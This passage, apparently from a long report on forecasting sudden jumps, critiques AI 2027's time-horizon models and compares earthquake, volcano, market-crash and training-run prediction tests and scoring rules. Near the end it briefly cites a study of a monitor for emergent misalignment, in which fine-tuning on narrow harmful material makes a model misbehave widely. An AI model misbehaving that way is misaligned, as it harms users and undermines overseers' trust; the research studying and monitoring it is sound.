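which is the curve from the LessWrong post with an exponent of 6.6. The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, points out that the starting horizon, H₀, has no effect on the date of the singularity. A model that could manage only a nanosecond of work today would reach infinity on the same day as one that could manage an hour.

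The forecasters predicted when the horizon would cross a finite threshold, which is an improvement on predicting only a singularity. But on the superexponential curve, the choice of threshold changes the predicted date surprisingly little. Nikola Jurkovic set the threshold at 1.5 months of work and Eli Lifland set it at 10 years, about 80 times as long. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, the curve crosses the first threshold after 29 months and the second after 37. A plain exponential with the same first doubling time would take 45 and 73 months. These figures leave out a further speed-up that the model added for AI's help with research.

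titotal fitted this curve and another faster-than-exponential curve with the same number of parameters to METR's 11 points, and both fit equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that a bug had made the median date nine months too early. Fixing it, along with other corrections, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The response agrees that many curves fit the past, but argues that an imperfect model is better than intuition alone.

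They also defended the singularity and said they should have given it more weight. Because METR measures tasks in human working time, an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, and the horizon could become infinite with finite resources only if it grew faster than exponentially. Their other argument is that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than it seems, because long tasks draw on the same abilities. titotal doubts this for current AI, which has far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from.

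The first argument is reasonable, but it implies that the infinity comes from the scale used to measure progress. The same forecasters expect the ECI to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective computing power while the time horizon bends upwards. If they are right, the same AI progress would reach infinity on the time horizon and continue at a steady pace on the ECI. The date when the horizon became infinite would then give little idea of how much had changed that day.

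Without an agreed measure and size, people also disagree about whether the forecast is doing well. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that AI 2027's published graph showed a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, whereas METR had just measured 25 minutes for GPT-5. titotal had already shown that the timeline model did not produce that graph. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario implied. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers progress several months ahead of the scenario, based on how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. Naam and Zvi could both be right, since they are measuring different things.

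### Probabilities between a minimum and a maximum

Seismologists faced a similar problem with earthquake sizes. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become ten times less frequent with each extra unit of magnitude. The law sets no maximum magnitude. If it held at every magnitude, the average seismic moment would be infinite, because moment, like energy, grows about 32-fold per unit while frequency falls only tenfold. Faults have finite lengths and plates move at finite speeds, so the law has to fail above some magnitude.

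One common solution is to taper the distribution. The probability that an earthquake above the minimum moment M₀ reaches at least M becomes

P(M) = (M₀/M)^β × exp((M₀ − M)/Mc)

The first factor is the Gutenberg–Richter law, with β about 2/3. The second is close to 1 for small earthquakes and falls steeply once M passes the corner moment, Mc. The table shows the second factor's effect for a minimum magnitude of 6 and a corner magnitude of 8.

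| Magnitude at least | Without a taper | With a taper |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 1% | 0.37% |
| 8.5 | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 9 | 0.1% | practically zero |

The taper hardly changes the forecast for ordinary earthquakes, for which there is plenty of data, but for the largest ones it replaces an extrapolation with a judgement based on physics.

A bounded magnitude forecast for AI can use the same shape. Suppose the size, s, is the factor by which a new model's time horizon exceeds the trend. The forecaster sets the minimum at 2, β at 1 and the corner at 8, and rules out anything above 32. If a jump occurs, the formula gives these probabilities:

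| Size of the jump | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 times the trend | 61% |
| 4 to 8 times | 27% |
| 8 to 16 times | 10% |
| 16 to 32 times | 2% |

The constants are invented, but a planner could use a forecast in this form. If the chance of any jump in the next window is 2%, the chance of one that exceeds the trend by a factor of at least eight is about 0.24%. The planner can weigh that chance against the cost of preparing for such a jump. A tester can also score the forecast against the jump that occurs, even if it is small.

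The corner and the maximum are hard to choose. Seismologists can estimate β from thousands of earthquakes, but few of those are near the top of the range, and seismologists have set the maximum too low before. The magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan in 2011 was larger than official assessments had allowed for on that part of the coast. Forecasters should therefore explain their choice of maximum, so that others can judge whether it is too low.

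### Limits of the measure and limits of the process

Some upper limits on a forecast jump come from the test itself. A model that scores 90% on a benchmark can gain at most 10 points, however much its abilities improve. METR's original task suite could not measure time horizons much above 16 hours. These limits correctly bound the next score, but they don't help someone prepare for the model's effects.

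A forecaster also can't reliably infer a test's ceiling from its early results. AI 2027 fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, its figure for the best human. It assumed that scores would level off at 2.0 and reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. But all of those ceilings are above 1.5, and titotal notes that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. When he estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve put the latest models already close to the maximum, which he didn't believe either.

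The choice of scale also affects what a size means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so claims about big leaps and small steps have no firm basis. A forecaster can still state a checkable size in hours of METR's time horizon, but she shouldn't treat equal multiples of the horizon as equal gains in ability.

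A forecaster can also set a maximum by examining the process that produces the jump. A training run needs chips, electricity, data and time, and she can estimate how much of each a company could obtain before its next release. Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing power has usually come with a fourfold longer horizon, and that the largest available data centre allows a 30-fold increase. The horizon could then grow about eightfold from computing power alone. She would also have to allow for better methods, whose effect is harder to bound.

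Recent evidence suggests that this allowance should be generous. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. A maximum based only on computing power would have missed this acceleration. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

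### How often the next jump is the largest yet

A forecaster without a good model of the process may use the largest past jump as her maximum. A simple rule gives the chance that a later jump will exceed it, whatever distribution the sizes follow.

Suppose there have been n jumps, all of different sizes, and another is coming. Assume that the n + 1 sizes are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. There are (n + 1)! possible orders. The largest jump comes last in n! of them, because the other n can be in any order. The probability that the next jump exceeds all earlier ones is therefore

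n! / (n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1)

With four past jumps, the next one has a 20% chance of being the largest yet. The chance falls to 10% with nine past jumps and 5% with 19. More generally, the largest of n + m jumps is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that at least one of the next m is larger than all of the first n is m/(n + m). After nine past jumps, the next three therefore have a 25% chance of including a new record.

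The rule also gives a rough forecast of ordinary sizes. The next jump exceeds the kth largest so far with probability k/(n + 1), so with nine past jumps it has an even chance of exceeding the fifth largest. A forecaster could base nine tenths of her distribution on the past jumps and assign the remaining tenth to sizes between the largest jump so far and a maximum based on the process. She can't use the rule to spread that last tenth, because it doesn't predict how far a new record will exceed the old one.

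Exchangeability is a strong assumption for AI. The rule can't apply to raw scores, because they rise over time and new leaders routinely set records. It might apply to the amounts by which models exceed a stated trend. If those amounts are growing, perhaps because AI is speeding up research, the chance of a record is higher than 1/(n + 1). The forecaster might also be comparing the next jump with a record that is mostly measurement error, for example if the largest jump so far were the apparent doubling at Opus 4.6.

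## How forecasts of rare events are tested

A sound test has five steps, in this order: define the event, freeze the rule, choose the null model, record the forecast, and score it once. The order matters because if a question is left open until the outcome is known, the forecaster can settle it in her own favour, even without meaning to.

### From definition to score

A forecast has to define its event in detail. In *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, Jackson drafts a sample prediction of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the California region during 1996. He specifies the magnitude scale, the catalogues that will supply the magnitude and location, the date on which to consult them, the maximum depth and the time zone. A forecast about METR's time horizon would have to specify the version of the task suite, the success rate and the treatment of cheating. The forecaster should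 also say whether the forecast expires after the first qualifying event or covers later ones.

An alarm rule usually has at least three constants that must be set before the test: how far back its data go, the threshold for an alarm, and how long the alarm lasts. Jackson allows a rule to take in new data during the test, but only through a procedure fixed in advance.

The null model gives the chance of success without any skill. If events come at random at an average rate r, the chance of at least one in a period t is

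p₀ = 1 − e^(−rt)

The California region has about 1.5 earthquakes a year that meet Jackson's definition, so his sample prediction has a 78% chance of coming true by luck. If events cluster, the null model has to include the clustering.

A third party should date the record of a forecast. A forecaster who wants to keep her forecast secret for a while can publish its hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file and that changes if the file does. She should record every forecast she makes, because one success means little if an unknown number of failures went unpublished.

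The researcher then scores the forecasts on the date and by the measure she named beforehand. Zhang and colleagues require that anyone be able to tell whether a forecast succeeded without further interpretation. If she improves the rule after seeing the score, she has to test the improved rule on new events.

### The error diagram

The simplest way to score alarms is the error diagram, also called the Molchan diagram. Its horizontal axis is τ, the share of time under alarm, and its vertical axis is ν, the share of events missed. A forecaster who never raises an alarm is at the top left (τ = 0, ν = 1), and one who keeps an alarm on all the time is at the bottom right (τ = 1, ν = 0). Someone who switches alarms on at random for 20% of the time catches about 20% of the events. Random alarms therefore lie along the diagonal ν + τ = 1, and a useful indicator lies below it. Lowering the alarm threshold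 catches more events but increases the time under alarm, so each indicator traces a curve.

Grasso and Zaliapin (2004) drew this curve in *Predictability of volcano eruption* for 15 eruptions of Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on Réunion, between 1988 and 2001. Their rule raised an alarm when the number of small earthquakes in the past few days passed a threshold. The alarm ended after a set number of days or when an eruption began. The best version used five days for both the earthquake count and the alarm. It predicted 65% of the eruptions, about ten of the 15, with alarms on for less than 20% of the time.

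Random alarms with the same coverage would catch three eruptions on average, and ten or more only about once in 9,000 attempts. But that calculation assumes a single rule fixed in advance. Grasso and Zaliapin tried counting periods and alarm lengths of up to 30 days and thresholds from 1 to 100 earthquakes, which allows roughly 90,000 combinations. Many of these overlap, but the search still required some correction, which they did not include in their significance test. They also made the prediction retrospectively.

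More than 90% of the alarms were false. Alarms covered 20% of the 13 years, or about 950 days, which is equivalent to some 190 five-day alarms for ten eruptions. An eruption was still about three times as likely during an alarm as on an average day (65%/20%). The main curve on an error diagram doesn't show the share of alarms that were correct, which also depends on how common eruptions are, so the two researchers plotted false alarms separately.

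Their choice of event also affected the result. They tried to predict when magma starts to leave its underground reservoir. If they had chosen the appearance of lava instead, a threshold of 60 earthquakes a day would have given warning of all 15 eruptions, but usually only a few hours ahead.

### Scoring probabilities and sizes

An alarm is either on or off, so it can't distinguish a forecaster who is nearly certain from one who is mildly worried. For probabilities, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe the logarithmic score as one of the two most popular measures:

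score = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

A lower logarithmic score is better, and the score is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. The information gain is how much better the forecaster scores than a baseline. For a single forecast, it is log₂(p/p₀), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and p₀ is the probability the baseline gave to it.

Suppose an event occurs in 10% of windows, and a forecaster gives it a 40% chance in the next one.

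| | Event occurs | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's probability | 40% | 60% |
| Baseline's probability | 10% | 90% |
| Information gain | +2 bits | −0.58 bits |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to events with a base rate of 10%, and her logarithmic score is compared with the score for always forecasting the base rate. If events follow 40% of her forecasts, she gains 0.45 bits per forecast on average. If they follow only 10%, she loses 0.33 bits per forecast and would have done better to repeat the base rate. She breaks even at about 23%.

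A forecaster who exaggerates should expect a worse logarithmic score. If she believes the chance is 40% but says 80%, she should expect to lose about 0.1 bits instead of gaining 0.45. Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster can't expect to improve it by stating anything other than her real belief. The logarithmic score also gives her an infinite penalty if an event happens after she said it had no chance.

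Jackson's likelihood-ratio test adds up these gains over all the windows. The tester then simulates many records from the null model and many from the forecaster's probabilities, and checks whether the observed total would be unusual under either model. The test can reject the null model, the forecaster's model, both or neither.

The same score works for the size of a jump if the forecaster treats "no jump" as one of the possible sizes. In the invented forecast from the previous section, a jump had a 2% chance of occurring and, if it occurred, a 27% chance of exceeding the trend by a factor of four to eight. The forecast probability of a jump of that size was therefore 0.02 × 0.27, or 0.54%.

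The logarithmic score gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose two forecasters each gave a 10% chance to a jump of 8 to 16 times the trend, and one of that size occurs. The first had put the other 90% on 4 to 8 times, and the second on 2 to 4 times. Their logarithmic scores are identical, although the first was closer. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) separates them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

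F(z) is the forecast probability that the size will be at most z. The second term is 1 if the actual size, y, is at most z, and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the squared errors of the forecast at every possible threshold. In a simplified version that uses only the thresholds 4, 8 and 16, the first forecaster scores 0.81 and the second 1.62, and lower is again better.

### The forecaster's dilemma

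These scores work only if the tester includes every forecast. To show what happens when people check forecasts only after something extreme has occurred, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part. They compared a perfect forecaster, who knew the predictable part, with one who always gave the long-run average and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. That addition is two and a half times the typical spread of the outcomes.

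| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. An outcome in the top 5% usually got there partly by luck, so even a perfect forecast will have been too low. A forecaster who knows that people will check her forecasts only after a disaster does best by always predicting one, just as an alarm that always sounds has a hit rate of 100%.

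*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes an incentive to exaggerate forecasts of extreme events. If the event does not occur, nobody checks the forecast, and if it does, the forecaster benefits. The paper also argues that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation.

Skilled forecasters can suffer as a result. Lerch and colleagues recall that a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, by contrast, the public attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted it.

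The tester can avoid the bias by grouping forecasts by their stated probability instead of by outcome. For example, she can take all the time windows that the forecaster gave a 40% chance of containing the event and count how many did. If she cares most about extreme events, Lerch and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules that give those events extra weight without dropping the ordinary cases. After a sudden jump in AI capability, people will no doubt look for whoever predicted it, but they would also need to check how often that person had predicted jumps that didn't happen.

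### What a few events can show

Even a fair test may include too few events to show whether an indicator works. Suppose an indicator is on alarm 20% of the time, and two events occur, both during alarms. The chance of a useless indicator catching both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the result looks significant at the usual 5% level. But if researchers have tried 20 independent useless indicators, the chance that at least one catches both events is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. The best of the 20 would have to catch four out of four events, or five out of six, for the chance of such a result to fall below 5%.

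False alarms are just as hard to rule out. If an indicator has a false-alarm rate f, the chance of no false alarm in n independent quiet windows is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Quiet windows without a false alarm | 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate | 3/n |
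|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

In the earlier example with a 2% base rate, the false-alarm rate had to fall to about 1.6% before half of all alarms were genuine. To show a rate that low, a tester would need about 180 windows with no jump and no false alarm. If each window lasts three months, that would take about 45 years.

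The formula also applies to missed events. If an indicator catches two events out of two, the upper limit on the share of events it misses is 78%, so its true hit rate could be as low as 22%. Random alarms that cover 20% of the time would have an expected hit rate of 20%, which is almost as high.

### Parkfield: one earthquake, 16 years late

Magnitude 6 earthquakes struck Parkfield, on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, numbered the earthquakes in order and fitted a straight line to their dates. The line put the next one in January 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years on either side, so they expected it before 1993.

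The forecasters left the 1934 earthquake out of the fit because it had come about ten years early. Their model assumed that the fault normally broke when stress reached a fixed limit, but that foreshocks could occasionally trigger it sooner, as they may have done in 1934. Under this model, an earthquake could come early but never late. Fitting all six earthquakes gives 1983, plus or minus 17 years, so leaving one out had cut the stated uncertainty by more than two thirds.

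Bakun and Lindh cautioned in an endnote that the interval had extremely limited significance with so few data. They also cited a separate estimate that gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993, compared with 31% if earthquakes occurred at random. Later writers attached a figure of 95% to the forecast.

No such earthquake occurred by 1993. Relative to the 31% baseline, a forecast of 67% lost 1.1 bits and a forecast of 95% lost 3.8 bits. If one had occurred, the 95% forecast would have gained only 1.6 bits. The success would also have been weak evidence, because Jackson puts the chance of a qualifying earthquake by luck between 1983 and 1993 at 37%.

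The scientists at Parkfield also issued short-term alarms. In October 1992, after a magnitude 4.7 earthquake, they warned the public of a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. They issued another 72-hour alert in November 1993. No magnitude 6 earthquake followed either alert. If both alerts gave a 37% chance and that figure was right, two misses would still happen about 40% of the time. The Los Angeles Times (1993) counted 11 notices and alerts of possible earthquakes or volcanic activity in California since 1982, none of which was followed by the event within the stated time. Officials had issued them under various criteria, so they can't be scored as repeated trials of one rule.

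Roeloffs and Langbein (1994), colleagues of the forecasters, wrote in *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* that the studies behind the 95% figure now appeared over-simplified. A magnitude 6 earthquake struck on 28 September 2004, more than 16 years after the central date. Even the wider interval, calculated with the 1934 earthquake included, would have ended around 2000.

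Whether the forecast was at least right about the kind of earthquake depends partly on how "kind" is defined. The 2004 earthquake was about the expected size and broke the expected stretch of fault. But according to CISN, a Californian seismic network, the fault broke from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction to the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, and there was no magnitude 5 foreshock like those that came 17 minutes before the main shocks in 1934 and 1966.

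In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, the critics Jackson and Kagan (2006) judge that the 1985 prediction failed in both timing and character, and that it was too vague to count as a proper earthquake prediction. They add that a simple null hypothesis would have given reason to expect an earthquake like the one in 2004. They also object that later versions of the underlying model have more adjustable parameters and are therefore harder to prove wrong.

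Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, concluded from the lack of obvious precursors that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable. The lack of precursors at Parkfield is stronger evidence than most failures to find one, because the earthquake struck in the middle of a dense network of instruments that scientists had installed to look for them. A scientist told Missoula Current that the experiment had succeeded in collecting good data but not in finding a way to predict earthquakes.

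### M8: many earthquakes and a disputed baseline

The M8 algorithm, developed by Vladimir Keilis-Borok and Vladimir Kossobokov, avoids waiting for a single fault to rupture by looking for patterns in past earthquakes inside large circles around the world. When the patterns in a circle meet its criteria, it declares a five-year "time of increased probability" for a strong earthquake there. Zhang and colleagues report that real-time testing began in 1992 and continues with updates every six months, so the alarms are on record before the earthquakes.

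According to an early count, the M8 algorithm predicted 39 of 44 strong earthquakes with alarms that covered only 20% of the available space and time. This would be an excellent result on an ordinary error diagram, since M8 missed 11% of the earthquakes and random alarms with the same coverage would miss 80%.

Jackson objects to the baseline. Most strong earthquakes occur in a small part of the map, so alarms at random times in the active areas would catch far more than 20% of them. For example, if 80% of strong earthquakes occurred in a quarter of the area, alarms covering that quarter for 80% of the time would take up 20% of space and time but catch 64% of the earthquakes with no skill in timing. M8's 89% would still be higher, but by much less. A fairer diagram would measure an alarm by the share of earthquakes expected during it under the null model, instead of by its area and duration.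 Jackson acknowledges that this share is difficult to estimate because strong earthquakes are rare and the catalogues are short.

He also points out that M8 doesn't specify how much the probability increases, or whether the increase is relative to other places or to other times in the same place. A tester therefore can't give it a logarithmic score.

The developers consider the real-time results a success. The title of a 1999 paper by Kossobokov and colleagues, which Grasso and Zaliapin cite, claims "statistically significant advance prediction" of the largest earthquakes around the Pacific from 1992 to 1997. The developers recorded the alarms in advance, so the predictions did not rely on hindsight, but their statistical significance still depends on the baseline used for comparison.

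### The financial bubble experiment

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, and his colleagues apply a time-to-failure curve to asset prices. They expect imitation among traders to make a bubble grow faster and faster until it ends in a crash or levels off. Their log-periodic curve adds oscillations that speed up as the end approaches:

ln P = A + B|t − tc|^α + C|t − tc|^α cos(ω ln|t − tc| + φ)

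P is the price and tc is the most probable time for the bubble to end. The first two terms are a power law like those fitted to earthquakes, and the third is the oscillation. Critics worry about fitting the curve's seven parameters to noisy data. *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2010) classes the curve among "sloppy" functions, whose parameters can change a lot without much effect on the fit.

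The method's reputation grew after a successful forecast of a fall in share prices in October 1997. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues disclosed an earlier failure. In 1995 Sornette had privately predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds for the end of May. One of Laloux's co-authors bought $1 million of options based on the prediction, but the crash didn't happen. Laloux and colleagues argued that one success in at least two trials is not statistically significant.

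They also tested a simpler form of the log-periodic pattern, in which the gaps between successive market lows shrink by a constant factor. The gaps in the American S&P 500 index from 1994 onwards were 403, 182 and 97 days. Each was about half the one before, so the next should have been about 48 days, and it was 44. The pattern then required another low about 20 days later, at the end of November 1997, but none occurred.

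Another critic, Feigenbaum, found that if he left out the last year of data before the crash of October 1987, the best fit predicted a crash in June 1986. In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen replied that they would not have issued a forecast so far in advance. But they conceded that their earlier papers had not stated a precise method for predicting crashes, so nobody can check what they would have done.

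Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) tried to settle the matter in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* with forecasts made in advance. They scanned thousands of price series, fitted the curve over many periods, and used the spread of fitted end dates to set a window of likely dates. They published hashes of their forecasts with an independent timestamp and promised to reveal every forecast, successful or not, about six months later.

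The recording was exemplary, but they had not defined success. They said they would have liked to define it precisely, and left that for future work. The first four forecasts show why a precise definition matters.

| Asset | Window with 60% probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stopped in the window, but the largest fall, 11%, came later |
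| European corporate bond index | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth slowed one to two months before publication |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall began in the window |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall began in the window, then the price recovered |

The forecasters counted Brazil and gold as successes and cotton as a partial success or failure. They said the bond bubble had been real but had ended just before their forecast. Under a stricter test requiring a fall of at least 10%, cotton would have been a hit and Brazil a miss. Nobody had calculated how often a fast-rising asset falls by that much over a period of that length, so even two clear hits could not show skill.

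The end of a bubble was also hard to identify afterwards. On 3 May 2010 the group reported that gold priced in dollars had left its bubble. Nine days later, in the second round of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010), the group listed gold futures priced in Swiss francs as a current bubble.

In the third and much larger round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, forecast a range of dates for the end of the bubble in each of 25 assets. They later scored each forecast −1, 0 or 1, a scale they called "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 end-date forecasts scored 1, and three scored −1.

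But the 25 tests were not independent, because at least 20 of the assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data in the analysis. Shares in Bombay, Hong Kong and London, corn and cotton all fell at about the same time, so the many successes may count as little more than one. The lead time was also short, because the team wrote the forecasts on 11 November and posted the hash on the 12th.

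The group deliberately chose moderate corrections because crashes on the scale of 1987 or 2008 come once or twice a decade. At that rate, collecting even the four events needed to single out one indicator from 20 would take 20 to 40 years, and a reliable test would take too long for an academic career.

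## Forecasting when an ability appears during training

Researchers can train small AI models to produce sudden jumps in ability at will, whereas people who study market crashes may wait decades for enough of them to occur. For example, Howe trained 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card.

### Grokking and induction heads

Researchers have studied two sudden changes in small models especially closely. The first is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In one task, they gave the network half of a division table and tested it on the other half. The network got the training half almost perfectly right in under 1,000 steps (updates to its parameters). On the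 unseen half, it made very little progress until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to get close to perfect.

A long plateau doesn't always end in generalisation. On one of the harder tables, the networks never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the entries. Someone watching only the accuracy scores couldn't have told such a run from one that was about to generalise.

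Some progress does happen during the plateau. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small network had learned to do modular addition by turning it into rotation around a circle. This mechanism grew gradually during training, and the network then removed the components that had memorised individual answers. The growth before the jump was measurable, but the team had to understand the finished network first to know what to measure.

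The second change is the formation of induction heads, the components that let a model copy repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, through training. Induction heads formed early and abruptly in models of every size that had more than one layer.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the mechanism into five steps, two for the previous-token head and three for the induction head. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. At "Lovelace", the previous-token head looks back and stores a copy of "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head searches the stored copies for a match, finds the one at "Lovelace", and predicts "Lovelace".

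The induction head has nothing to search until the previous-token head works, so there is a mechanical reason to expect the previous-token head to form first. Most of the precursors in earthquake research lacked such a reason. A one-layer model can't form this circuit because the induction head must read the previous-token head's output from an earlier layer.

### Earlier attempts at a forecast

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether a network would grok, but not when. They trained networks on modular addition for 10,000 steps with many combinations of learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and weight decay (a pressure towards small parameters), and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. The settings with strong oscillations were largely the ones whose networks later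 generalised.

A researcher could use the oscillations to stop runs that are unlikely to grok after 4% of the training. But she chose the settings that differed between runs, so a fair test would measure whether the oscillations predict grokking better than those settings alone. The team also noted that high learning rates increase oscillations without necessarily producing grokking, which can cause false alarms.

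Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predicted when induction heads would form, using only settings known before training begins. Their formula for the number of training tokens is

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of text sequences the model sees per step, C is the length of each sequence in tokens, and T is a constant of about 574,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the heads should start to form after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. Doubling the number of sequences raises the number of tokens needed to 71 million but lowers the number of steps to about 2,200. Model size made no significant difference.

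The formula's predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986. However, the number of tokens per step ranged from about 500 to 2 million, and even a rough formula can correlate highly over such a wide range. The OLMo models also provide some conflicting evidence. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out because they thought its first public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after the change. Howe found that the first OLMo generation was still below his copying threshold at 8 billion tokens. The two accounts may be compatible, because the formula predicts when the heads start to form, while Howe measured when the model could copy competently.

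Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all, by training 60 models on text with controlled amounts of repetition. The most important factor was reliability, meaning how often a recurring token is followed by the same token as before. When reliability was 10%, induction heads never formed. These forecasts involve no alarm during training, so they have no false-alarm rate. They are also the same for any two runs with the same settings.

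In *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer looked for critical slowing down inside training runs. They derived a quantity analogous to heat capacity in physics and used it as an early warning of gradual ("second-order") transitions. Howe notes that they applied such indicators in four settings but reported neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate. Critical slowing down produced many false alarms in lakes, so finding it before a few known transitions doesn't show that it would work as an alarm.

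Tests need to measure lead time as well as false alarms. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which a model that receives further training on narrow, harmful material starts to misbehave more widely. None of the monitor's false positives came from the 12 runs that stayed benign. But in the 24 runs with both an alarm and an event, the alarm came before the event in four, after it in four and at the same step in 16, so the median lead time was zero. The gradient norm, a measure of how strongly training is pushing on the parameters, may give an earlier signal. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* cites work by Arnold and Lörch in which the gradient norm peaked well before the behaviour changed.

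### Thirty runs with different random seeds

Howe wanted to predict when an individual run would learn to copy. He trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed, so the formula based on settings would predict the same time for all of them.

The models learned an artificial language in which each token's probabilities depended on the token before it and some stretches of text repeated. The researcher varied the distance between a stretch and its repetition. In his first design, the models could find the right token by its position and copy it without induction heads, a flaw he found in a trial.

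All 30 models learned to copy, between step 5,650 and step 7,400. The alarm went off when the previous-token score reached 0.10, the same rule used on public models. Models with earlier alarms nearly always learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995), where 1 would mean that the two orders were identical. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to the point when the model learned to copy, and it ranged only from 825 to 1,125 steps.

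Howe compared this rule with a training-loss threshold chosen with full hindsight. Both rules ranked the runs equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but the loss rule was detecting the jump as it happened. Its median lead time was 50 steps, and in the worst case its alarm came 25 steps after the event. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only measure for this comparison. He reports this as a mistake in his design and now requires a lead time alongside every correlation.

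Loss can be even less informative. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a tiny model on Shakespeare and found a point at which it switched from producing fragments to producing coherent words. The switch was visible in statistics about the model's vocabulary but not in its loss curve.

Howe used split-conformal prediction to turn alarms into forecasts of when an ability would appear. Howe measured the forecast errors on the first 15 runs, used them to set a margin around each new forecast, and tested the resulting intervals on the other 15 runs. With 15 runs and a target of 90% coverage, the standard version of the method uses the largest error as the margin. If the runs are exchangeable, a new run has a 1 in 16 chance of a larger error, because each of the 16 runs is equally likely to have the largest. The intervals were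 300 steps wide, and all 15 test runs fell inside them.

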